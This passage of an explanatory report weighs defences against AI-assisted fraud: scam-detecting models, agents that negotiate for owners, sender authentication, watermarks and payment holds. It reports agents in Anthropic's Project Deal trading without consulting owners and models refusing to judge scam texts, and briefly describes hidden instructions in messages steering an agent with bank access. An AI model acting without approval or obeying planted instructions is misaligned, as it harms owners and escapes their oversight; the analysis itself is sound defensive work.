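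Some of the misses may not be mistakes, since people also post messages on these forums when they're unsure whether the messages are scams. False alarms would probably be more common on a real phone, because the honest texts came from a collection of general conversations, which look less like scams than a real bank alert does. Newer models may miss fewer scams and raise fewer false alarms.

Training a model to detect fraud can help a lot or make things worse. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that small models trained on labelled scams recognized scam scenarios with 99% accuracy, compared with 97% and 87% for two commercial models. But one of Lu and Butler's models, which had been trained to detect fraud using artificial transcripts, wrongly flagged 60.2% of honest conversations. A buyer should therefore test such a filter on the kind of messages it will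 receive.

Some models also refuse to judge a message. GPT-5 refused 6,149 of the scam texts, or about 3.5%, because of content such as bad language. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) reported a similar problem with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They were almost perfect on the transcripts of 100 calls but did worse on the recordings, mainly because they refused calls with swearing, threats or people impersonating the police. These are common in real scam calls, so a screening system should pass anything the model refuses to a person for review.

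### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one message in 1,000 is dishonest, and software flags 97% of dishonest messages and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 97 of the 100 dishonest ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 97 of the 1,096 flagged messages, or about 9%, are dishonest.

The software is still worth having. If each check costs $5 and each fraud costs $2,000, checking all 100,000 messages would cost $500,000 and prevent $200,000 in losses. Checking only the flagged messages would cost $5,480 and prevent $194,000 in losses. Deleting the flagged messages unread would save the $5,480 but lose 999 honest messages, so checking is better if an honest message is worth more than about $5.50.

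People who find that ten alarms out of eleven are false may stop checking them. One solution is to skip messages that are very unlikely to be dishonest. SK Telecom's scam-call detector does not analyse calls from saved contacts or registered business numbers, according to Financial News (2025). If nine calls in ten come from these numbers and none of them are scams, skipping them helps as much as cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth.

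| What the software analyses | False alarm rate | Frauds caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Cost of checking flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 calls | 1% | 97 | 999 | 9% | $5,480 |
| Only the 10,000 from unknown numbers | 1% | 97 | 99 | 49% | $980 |
| All 100,000 calls | 0.1% | 97 | 100 | 49% | $985 |

The drawback is that a fraudster who has taken over a friend's phone gets through unexamined.

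Phone companies rarely publish the figures needed for such a table. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* criticizes KT for reporting 90.3% accuracy among 1,528 flagged calls that it could verify, but no false alarm rate. The 90.3% seems to be the share of those calls that were scams. It excludes any flagged calls that couldn't be verified and doesn't count scams the software missed. KT admitted that the software had wrongly flagged some ordinary calls about bills and payments.

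By KT's estimate, its voice phishing detector analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 with 91.6% accuracy and prevented losses of about 71 billion won, or roughly $50 million (*KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*, Asia Business Daily). Accuracy across all calls would be a poor measure, because if one call in 1,000 is a scam, software that never gives a warning is accurate 99.9% of the time.

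*How Android provides the most effective protection* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025) reports that Google's Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. This total includes warnings as well as blocked messages, so it reflects how widely people use the software, not how often it is right. In a survey that Google ran with the pollster YouGov, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many scams fraudsters send them.

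Android's scam call detector works entirely on the phone, is off by default and sends Google no recording or transcript, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Keeping call data on the phone protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a scam call detected on one phone does not automatically train the software to protect other phones.

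Warnings seem to affect people who see them. In tests of *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a system that predicts what a scammer will do next, users became more suspicious during scams and stayed that way. The predictions helped turn vague suspicion into certainty, presumably because the scammer then did what the system had predicted.

### Agents that question and negotiate

Besides flagging a message, a personal AI agent, software that acts on one person's behalf, could look up the sender, compare a request with past invoices or ask the sender questions. Model fees for the automated phishing tool from 2024 were about four cents to research a target and write an email. If an agent could research a sender for the same price, and its owner took ten seconds to read the result, a check would cost about 15 cents. The fake $50 renewal notice, which wasn't worth a $2 check, would then be worth checking if more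 than 0.3% of notices were fake, compared with 4% at $2 a check.

The agent can also negotiate with the sender or the sender's agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded used goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees, one of whom ended up with a snowboard he already owned. Alongside this real market, the company ran two simulated ones in which each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

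Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. This is a lot when the median price is $12. The owners didn't notice, rating Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. The owners were volunteers trading with colleagues, so a stranger's agent might exploit a weak agent much more.

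A more capable agent doesn't always get its owner a better deal, though. In simulated supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers using GPT-4o-mini had expected earnings of $2,782, and buyers using the much stronger GPT-5.2 had $2,059, after accounting for failed negotiations and deals that lost money. The stronger model tended to divide the gains more evenly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in bargaining where one side knew more than the other, and the gains went the opposite way from what game theory predicts. Neither an agent's general ability nor economic theory is a reliable guide, so people choosing an agent should look at how it performs in the kind of deal they need.

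*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two proposals for protecting people whose agents are weak. One is to provide everyone with a basic agent, and the other is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar ability. The paper also points out that agents could reduce inequality by giving users more power against large online platforms.

### How an agent can fail its owner

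An agent that reads strangers' messages can itself be a target. A message might contain fake credentials, invented reviews or instructions meant for the agent. An agent with access to its owner's bank account and private files could do a lot of damage if it acted on them. It is safer to let the agent read and advise but require the owner's approval for payments. In Anthropic's experiment, agents traded without consulting anyone, which Anthropic notes they shouldn't normally do.

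Agents also make poor choices when nobody is trying to trick them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. When the software showed them the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal choice. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Customers' gains also fell when agents saw 100 search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A fraudster's software can reply first, so an agent should wait for several offers before comparing them.

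Everyone who uses the same model shares its weaknesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that AI agents' biases are more uniform than people's, and that sellers can learn to exploit them by trial and error without understanding why a tactic works. In Herley's model, people with different weaknesses were harder to exploit because each type needed its own scheme. If millions of people use one agent, a single scheme may work on all of them. Shared weaknesses also make a second check less useful. Two filters that each miss 10% of frauds will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they run on the same model and miss the same frauds.

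The agent's provider may also have other customers. A company that sells advertising earns money from messages that its users might prefer to discard. *Vertical tacit collusion* describes how a platform can profit when sellers exploit shoppers' agents, which weakens its reason to serve shoppers honestly. The platform and the sellers don't need to agree on this, because each can do whatever raises its own profits. Commsrisk raises a similar concern about phone companies, which earn money from businesses that want to reach customers and may therefore build filters that let those businesses through. An agent that its owner pays for has less of a conflict, and 46% of the participants in Project Deal were willing to pay for one. But then people with less money may get worse protection.

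### When everyone relies on the software

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models what happens when many people must decide how far to trust AI. People in the model have five strategies: they can use the AI's answers as prompts for their own reasoning, work with it in several rounds, audit each answer before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept whatever it produces. Hila argues that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, so accepting everything can spread even if everyone would be better off with more checking.

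Suppose two firms share a blocklist that software compiles. Auditing it costs a firm $10 a week and removes errors that would cost each firm $8. If both firms audit and find different errors, each gains $6. If only one does, it loses $2 while the other gains $8. Whatever the other firm does, each is $2 better off not auditing, so neither audits and both gain nothing.

Hila also explains why people may stay with software that is getting worse. The benefit of using it is

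*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *n* is the number of users, *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort each user spends, and *r* is the benefit per user from doing the same as everyone else. Let *C* be 10 and *r* be 0.1. If the number of users grows from 10 to 50 and quality falls from 90 to 80, the benefit to each user still rises from 10 to 13. Quality falls in this model because mistakes spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Providers, for their part, may earn more by making their software look trustworthy than by making it reliable.

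This is a theory without data, and spam filters are a counterexample, since they improved as more people used them. The difference may be that users could see the spam that got through and report it. The owners of weak agents in Project Deal couldn't see what they had lost, so they had nothing to report. Hila argues that institutions can reduce the problem with audits, disclosure rules and penalties, but are unlikely to eliminate it. A finance department could have its clerk recheck one in 50 of the requests that the software passes. At $10 a call, this would add an average of 20 cents per request.

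### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Heiding and colleagues conclude that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. They estimate profits by assuming that recipients click as often as in the experiment and that most emails get past the filters. They acknowledge that the largest profits may not last once people and companies adapt.

The success of spam filters suggests that defenders could do well. Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google, and now catches 20% more spam with the help of language models. People who expect this to continue assume that tailored frauds will share enough features for a provider to recognize them, and that the few that get through will do little harm.

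We can compare these positions by calculating a fraudster's profit per message against different filters. A filter that catches a fraction *k* of frauds reduces that profit from *R* − *c* to (1 − *k*)*R* − *c*. The figures below assume that every target uses the filter.

| Fraud | No filter | 81.2% caught (GPT-5, Lu and Butler) | 97.25% caught (Claude, Heiding and colleagues) | 99.9% caught (Gmail, all spam) |
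|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake $50 renewal notice | $0.45 | $0.04 | −$0.04 | −$0.05 |
| Automated phishing email | $1.67 | $0.27 | −$0.003 | −$0.05 |
| Bank-details request, written with AI | $198 | $35.60 | $3.50 | −$1.80 |

On these figures, a good filter could end the low-value frauds, but the bank-details request would remain profitable unless the filter caught more than 99% of such requests. Google's 99.9% mostly measures bulk mail, so we can't assume that Gmail does that well against tailored fraud. A fraudster can also test a draft on a public model and rewrite it until it passes. But the provider can see things the fraudster can't easily test, such as how many other people have just heard from the same new address. Defenders therefore seem likely to do best against frauds that need many victims, and the clerk should still call to check a request worth $20,000.

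### People who check for others

Bank staff, relatives and fact-checkers can also check messages on someone's behalf. This takes more time or money than using software, but people can ask questions that the victim hasn't thought of. A relative also hasn't spent two months talking to the scammer, as the victim of a romance scam may have. OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a service that alerts family members when SK Telecom's software detects a suspicious call. If a relative spends ten minutes checking each alert and only one alert in ten is right, finding each scam takes an hour and 40 minutes.

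LG Uplus, another South Korean phone company, sends employees with the police to visit people who may be in the middle of a scam and check their phones for malicious apps, according to GSMA's *Device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection*. The company also shares information about fraud with Woori Bank. LG Uplus customers presumably pay for the visits through their phone bills, including those who never need one.

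Banks see payments and phone companies see calls, so together they can detect more scams than either could alone. In a two-week test at the Industrial Bank of Korea, a system that combined both kinds of data stopped 26 cases of voice phishing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing 26 Cases of Voice Phishing*. If a bank employee spends 15 minutes calling a customer about a suspicious transfer, it costs the bank $10. A bank that has to refund victims recovers this money by preventing losses, but other banks have less reason to make the call, even if the customer is about to lose $20,000.

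Fact-checkers serve many readers at once, but most of those readers pay nothing, so the work depends on donors, subscribers or platforms, who may stop funding it. Meta, for example, ended its paid fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. A single fact-check can answer a false claim that a campaign has worded differently for each voter. But fact-checkers can't see private messages, so someone who receives the claim has to doubt it enough to send it in.

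## Verifying the sender and the origin of content

Filters, agents and bank staff all have to judge whether a message looks dishonest, which gets harder as fraudsters write better. Finding out who sent the message is often easier. The accounts clerk only needs to know whether the contractor wrote the email about new bank details. Software can help check this if the contractor signs its email digitally.

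A digital signature uses two linked keys. The sender keeps one secret and uses it to compute a code from the message. Anyone can use the other key, which is public, to confirm that the code matches. Changing one letter of the message breaks the match, and a forger who writes exactly like the sender can't produce the code without the secret key.

Most of the cost of signing email is in the setup. If the contractor pays a consultant $400 to set up signing and then sends 20,000 emails, that comes to two cents per email, and the receivers' software checks each signature for practically nothing. Checking by phone costs the clerk's firm $10 per call. But the contractor pays the whole $400 while other firms get much of the savings, so many senders don't set up signing.

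### Email addresses

Email's designers included no way to verify the sender, so anyone could put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now deal with this by checking the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its email.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sender's server sign each message. The receiver's server looks up the public key in the domain's records.
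- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) lets the owner state what receivers should do when neither check passes for the domain in the "From" line. They can deliver the email anyway, quarantine it or reject it.

Suppose a fraudster sends an email in the contractor's name from his own server. The clerk's email provider finds that the server isn't on the contractor's list and that the signature is missing. The clerk never sees the email if the contractor has chosen "reject", but may well see it if the contractor has chosen to do nothing.

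About half of the 12.8 million domains in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) used SPF, and the million highest-ranked domains used both SPF and DMARC more often than the rest. Adoption can rise quickly when an authority requires it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards within a year and work up to "reject". The share using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months and later passed 99%, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

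These checks confirm only the domain, and a fraudster can own a domain. Email from a look-alike address, with "contractor-billing" in place of "contractor", passes if the fraudster has set up the domain properly. Email from the contractor's real account also passes after a fraudster has broken into it. Suppose 100 of 5,000 requests to change bank details are fraudulent, and 40 of those forge the contractor's exact address. Blocking those 40 cuts the fraudulent share from 2% to 1.2%. The clerk should still call about the remaining requests, since a $10 call is worthwhile when more than 0.05% of them are fraudulent.

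### Phone numbers

Callers can also make a false number appear on the screen. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards for signing calls, the caller's phone company attaches a signed token that gives the number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they may use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means only that the call entered its network from somewhere else. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can warn the recipient.

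Phone companies pay for this and presumably pass the cost on to their customers. Canada's regulator told them to adopt the system from 30 November 2021, and the US has similar rules. But the system works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older line loses its token. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a proposed fix that sends the token separately from the call.

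A valid token shows which phone company signed the call, but the receiver has to trust what that company says about the caller. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that many companies give the wrong grade, and that about a quarter of signed calls graded B and about a third of those graded C were robocalls (automated calls). *Robocalls* (2026) cites researchers who were optimistic about the system in 2020 and later explained why it had failed to reduce robocalls. One reason is that a robocaller can rent a real number and have a company sign for it honestly. Signing could still make blocklists of phone numbers more useful, because a fraudster couldn't evade them by forging a number.

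### Photos, recordings and files

The main standard for media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program attaches a signed record of where a file came from, how people have edited it and whether AI was involved. Manufacturers and software companies bear most of the cost. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, Adobe has built it into Creative Cloud, and some image generators attach the records to their output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the records are optional and easy to lose. Screenshots and most uploads remove them.

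Even when a record survives, the standard guarantees only that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard was never meant to establish authenticity, although some of its advocates have overstated what it does. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, adds that an offline camera can't provide high confidence without secure hardware.

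Young and colleagues recommend combining the record of a file's origin with an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound. If a website strips the record, software can use the watermark to find a stored copy. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. Someone embarrassed by a real photo could use AI to change a patch of sky, so that websites label the whole picture as AI-modified. Showing viewers which part changed would help. If a watermark detector is public, a forger can keep altering a picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

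### Watermarks in text

A C2PA record needs a file that can hold it, such as a PDF, so it is little help with an ordinary email. A language model can instead watermark text by choosing certain words slightly more often. A detector built to recognise the pattern then estimates how likely it is that the model was involved. Anthropic commits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to marking text from every Claude model it launches in the EU from 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that the mark adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user.

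Paraphrasing can remove a mark that identifies text as AI-generated, and detectors do worse on short texts. The drafters of the EU's code on marking set a length threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with the main AI companies. A request to change bank details can easily be shorter than that.

Honest contractors also use AI. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release could carry the watermark even if a person wrote it and Claude only tidied it up. Suppose half of honest emails carry a watermark but only a quarter of fraudulent ones do, because fraudsters paraphrase or use models that add none. If 2% of requests are fraudulent, the chance of fraud is about 1% for a watermarked email and 3% for an unmarked one. The watermark would then be slightly reassuring, contrary to what most people would expect.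 The clerk should call in either case.

### When a missing signature is a warning

Let *f* be the share of items that are fake and *g* the share of genuine items that carry a signature. If no fake carries one, the chance that an unsigned item is fake is

*f* ÷ [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*)]

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are fake, acting on a genuine item is worth $20, acting on a fake costs $200, and a check costs $5. Checking is then the best choice when an item's chance of being fake is between 2.5% and 75%.

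| Genuine items with a signature | Unsigned genuine items | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned item is fake | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | 100 | 1.1% | Accept |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2.0% | Accept |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9.2% | Check |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% | Check |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 91% | Discard |

At 10% coverage, a missing signature barely changes the odds. Even at 50%, the receiver should treat unsigned items as before. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) draws the same conclusion for C2PA provenance records. To discourage people from stripping them, websites would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which makes sense only if nearly all content has one, whether or not AI made it.

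A signature is useless as evidence if fraudsters can get one as easily as honest senders can. If 10% of fakes and 10% of genuine items carry one, a signed item is as likely to be fake as an unsigned one.

Authentication can work without high coverage if receivers know that a particular sender signs everything. A contractor that sets DMARC to "reject" announces this to every email provider, which can then refuse unsigned email in the contractor's name even if most other domains sign nothing. Some owners of domains that never send email use SPF to forbid all email in their name. Photos have no equivalent, because an unsigned picture of a flood doesn't show which camera should have signed it. Authentication is therefore likely to help more when a message claims to come from a known organization than when it comes from a stranger.

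### One credential per person

A regulator that receives 500 comments on a proposal may need to know only that 500 different people wrote them, not who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove this without giving names. An issuer, perhaps a tax office, confirms that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The holder then proves to a website that they have a valid credential, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing else.

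With personhood credentials, a website sees only a pseudonym that works on that site. It can recognize a returning person but can't match them to their pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the issuer helps. curl's banned reporters could open new accounts for free. If the project had used these credentials, it could have kept them out without learning who they were.

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. The assumption about cryptography needs regular review as AI gets better at mathematics, and issuers should be able to replace a method that fails.

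Issuers would pay to check people, and holders would spend time enrolling. Coverage was still small when Adler and colleagues wrote. They pointed to British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant example and called for more pilots.

The main weakness is that a real person can rent out a credential, or use it to submit something AI wrote. Suppose a fraudster can rent one for $50. The automated phishing email earned a profit of $1.67 per message, so a service would have to cut him off before his 30th message to make the rental unprofitable. This could work for a journal or a public consultation, where few honest people submit 30 things, but it would work badly for email.

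### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeepers

Proof of origin can expose the people who provide it. A C2PA record can include when and where someone took a photo, which could endanger a witness to police violence. Personhood credentials protect privacy much better, but the same protection helps fraudsters. If one person uses a credential to cheat people on ten websites, each website has to catch him separately.

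As coverage rises, honest senders without signatures suffer more. At 99.9% coverage in the table, the receiver discards ten genuine items out of 9,900. The loss probably falls on the same senders each time, such as a person without identity papers, someone with an old phone, or a small firm that has set up its email badly, and they may never find out why nobody answers. It would be a small loss if it fell on senders at random.

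Whoever issues the credentials gains power over people who need them. An issuer could charge too much, refuse an unpopular group, or withdraw a critic's credential at a government's request. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, so that people can choose. This reduces each issuer's power but weakens the limit of one credential per person, because somebody with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts on a website that accepts them all. Under C2PA, whoever maintains the list of trusted signers has similar power, because the list determines whose camera or software a website will trust. A service can reduce the harm by offering people without a credential another way in, such as a slower manual check.

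### Origin and truth

An authenticated sender can still mislead people. The roofer whose letter left out the nine customers who sued could have signed it. Young and colleagues make the same point about C2PA, where trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

Labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after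 reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Most people believed the labels, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label, but the labels made no significant difference to support. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by an estimated +0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96), so it could have slightly reduced the messages' effect, but a reduction of more than a fifth is unlikely. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, which was also not a significant difference. Among older participants, it rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

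The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more credible than a plain legal label would. The policies were also obscure, few people had firm views on them, and GPT-4o wrote in a factual style. A label might matter more for an emotional appeal that seemed to come from a person.

Other studies have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which arguments were significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, particularly if the supposed human was an expert. In another, disclosure had little effect when the messages suited the reader's personality. If the second result is right, labels may help least against tailored messages. Labels still inform people who want to know whether a message came from AI, but on this evidence a regulator shouldn't count on them to protect voters from persuasion.

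### The law in December 2026

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form software can read and make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. According to the law firm Cobalt, anyone who uses AI to create deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose it. Providers don't have to mark content already in circulation.

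Shortly before the duties began, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. That grace period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The longer postponement, to December 2027 or August 2028, applies to high-risk AI systems, and the transparency duties remain in force.

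The EU AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the European Commission. Massin (2026) reports in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has its own watermark, SynthID, and is partnering with Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI. With a shared watermark, receivers would not have to try each company's detector in turn.

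California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and a law amending it, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers nearly every provider of generative AI that the public can use in California. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one that gives the provider, the system and the time, and offer a free tool for reading it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

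According to TechInformed, a 2025 amendment places further duties on large online platforms from 1 January 2027 and on makers of cameras and recorders from 2028. C2PA coverage could rise considerably if platforms begin to keep and display the records they now strip.

Neither law does much to protect the accounts clerk. The National Law Review notes that California's disclosure rules cover images, video and audio but not text. The EU's marking rule covers text, but a fraudster can run a freely available model on his own computer and remove the mark. The rule on visible labels is aimed at text for the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private email about an invoice, and a fraudster would ignore it anyway.

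### Calling back

The easiest method to adopt is to call back on a number the receiver already has, as the clerk does. It requires no signatures or issuers, so it works even if nobody else has adopted a verification method. A fraudster who has broken into the contractor's email account would also have to control its phone.

A call-back takes the receiver's time and a few minutes of the contractor's, but only when a request could do serious damage. It fails if the number on file is wrong. A patient fraudster might send the firm a new phone number in March and new bank details in April, so the clerk should confirm a change of phone number by calling the old one. A call-back also fails if the person who answers says yes without looking, so the clerk should ask them to read out the account number instead of reading it to them.

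Software could do part of this. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes a system that tests whether a caller has the number shown on the screen by sending a challenge that the caller's phone must answer. Unlike STIR/SHAKEN, it works on older phone networks as well as new ones. It would still confirm only the number, so the clerk would need to know whose number it was.

A family can prepare for a scam call from someone posing as a grandchild in jail by agreeing on a password. If four people spend five minutes choosing one, the one-time cost is about $13 of their time. They should choose it in person and avoid anything that could be found online, such as the dog's name. The grandparent asks the caller for the password and gives no hints. A fraudster won't know it, even with a perfect copy of the grandchild's voice. A frightened grandchild might forget it, so if the caller can't give it, the grandparent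 can hang up and ring the grandchild's usual number or the parents.

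## Delaying payments and deciding who bears the loss

A frightened grandparent may forget to ask for the family password. But the fraudster still has to collect the money, and a bank can slow or stop the transfer without knowing what the caller said. Payments are also much rarer than messages. A household that gets ten doubtful messages a week may pay someone new only once a month. Checking each new payee for five minutes would take an hour a year, while checking each doubtful message for 30 seconds would take more than four hours. Software can also examine a payment's amount, account number and name, and banks can sometimes get the money back.

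### The spammers' banks

The best early evidence for guarding payments comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the trade from the email to the delivery of goods. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam. Their software visited the websites and sorted the shops selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales organizations. The researchers then tried to buy from each major organization, using a new prepaid Visa card each time so that the records would show which bank received the money. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorized and 56 went through.

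Three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan accounted for over 60%. These percentages measure spam volume, so the banks' share of sales could differ. A spammer could replace a blocked web address for about a dollar. Finding a new bank took days or weeks, and the old bank might keep money it had withheld to cover refunds.

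Card networks soon tested the idea. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 sales organizations over two years and found that a reported account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. A test purchase of a few tens of dollars could therefore cost a seller hundreds of thousands of dollars.

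Sellers of pirated software suffered most. Microsoft began complaining about their accounts in November 2011, according to slides by Savage (2013), one of the researchers. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every programme selling pirated software had closed. That was a slight exaggeration, because two survived by switching from Microsoft's products to other firms' software.

Drug sellers mostly switched banks. After 32 of their accounts drew complaints and went out of use, 25 of the next purchases went through a different bank, and the seller had no working account in only four cases. Sellers also disguised what they were selling and demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers. This drove away customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reports that by 2016 rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists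 of suspected test buyers.

Visa and Mastercard did not always press hard. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* describes them continuing to serve dubious merchants as those merchants found new banks, and according to Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments*, the problem has worsened in recent years. Pressure on payments seems to work best when somebody pursues every seller and every replacement account, while occasional complaints only raise the sellers' costs.

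A fraudster who asks for a bank transfer can collect money more easily than a spammer's shop can, because any ordinary account will do. The account often belongs to a mule, someone who lets others move stolen money through their account. Suppose a mule account costs $300 and the bank freezes it after five payments. The account would then cost the fraudster $60 per payment, enough to make a fake $50 renewal notice unprofitable but too little to deter someone diverting $20,000.

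### When a hold is worth the delay

A bank that suspects a payment can hold it while somebody makes enquiries. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount, *h* the chance that a delay prevents the loss, and *D* the cost of delaying an honest customer. The bank should hold the payment if

*p* × *A* × *h* > *D*

Suppose a £5,000 payment has a 2% risk of fraud and a hold stops half of frauds. The left side is then £50, and the hold is worthwhile if delaying an honest customer costs less than about £51, because only 98% of the delayed customers are honest. If the victim would get some of the money back anyway, *A* should include only the rest.

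The required risk falls as the amount rises. The figures below assume that a delay costs £10 and stops half of frauds.

| Payment | Lowest fraud risk that justifies a hold |
|---|---|
| £100 | 20% |
| £1,000 | 2% |
| £5,000 | 0.4% |
| £50,000 | 0.04% |

Holding every payment would be wasteful. The most detailed figures are British and come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the victim is tricked into making. In the year from October 2024, such scams took £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers. At that rate, holding an average £5,000 payment would save 29p. If a delay costs £10, the bank has to pick out payments about 35 times riskier than average to justify it.

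A fraudster can stay below the bank's threshold by splitting a payment. A 0.4% risk of fraud justifies holding a single payment of £5,000, but if the money is split into ten payments of £500, the risk must be 4% to justify holding each one. Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters now ask for several smaller payments, so a bank should apply the rule to the total going to a new payee.

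*h* is the hardest number to estimate. A hold achieves nothing if the customer just waits for the bank to release the money. Some British banks have specialist teams who talk to customers during a suspected scam, a practice they call "breaking the spell". One firm added holds, new detection software and clearer warnings, and its losses were about 50% lower than the firm itself had forecast. Nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the holds.

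### Checking the name and buying time

A payee-name check is much less of a burden than a hold. The customer types the name of the person or company they mean to pay, and the bank compares it with the name on the receiving account before sending the money. If the names don't match, the bank warns the customer. The same comparison caught the diverted payment in Baltimore, but here it happens while the payer can still cancel.

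The check addresses only scams in which the money goes to somebody other than the person the victim meant to pay. It doesn't address those in which the intended recipient lied about what the money was for, so a sham investment company with an account in its own name passes. Customers can also ignore a warning, and a fraudster can prepare them for it by telling them that payments go through the company's "collection agent".

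Delaying a payment gives people longer to think. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay suspicious transfers for up to 72 hours longer than before, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) gives the maximum total delay as four business days. The bank must have reasonable grounds, based on objective facts, to suspect that someone other than the payer is being dishonest. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but isn't necessarily suspicious. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and end it as soon as its enquiries allow.

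This legal test may be stricter than the holding rule. Under that rule, a 0.4% risk justifies delaying a £5,000 payment if the delay costs £10, but a bank that expects 249 out of 250 such customers to be honest may struggle to show reasonable grounds for suspecting any one of them. The law requires the bank to cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but leaves honest customers to bear wider losses, such as a missed investment.

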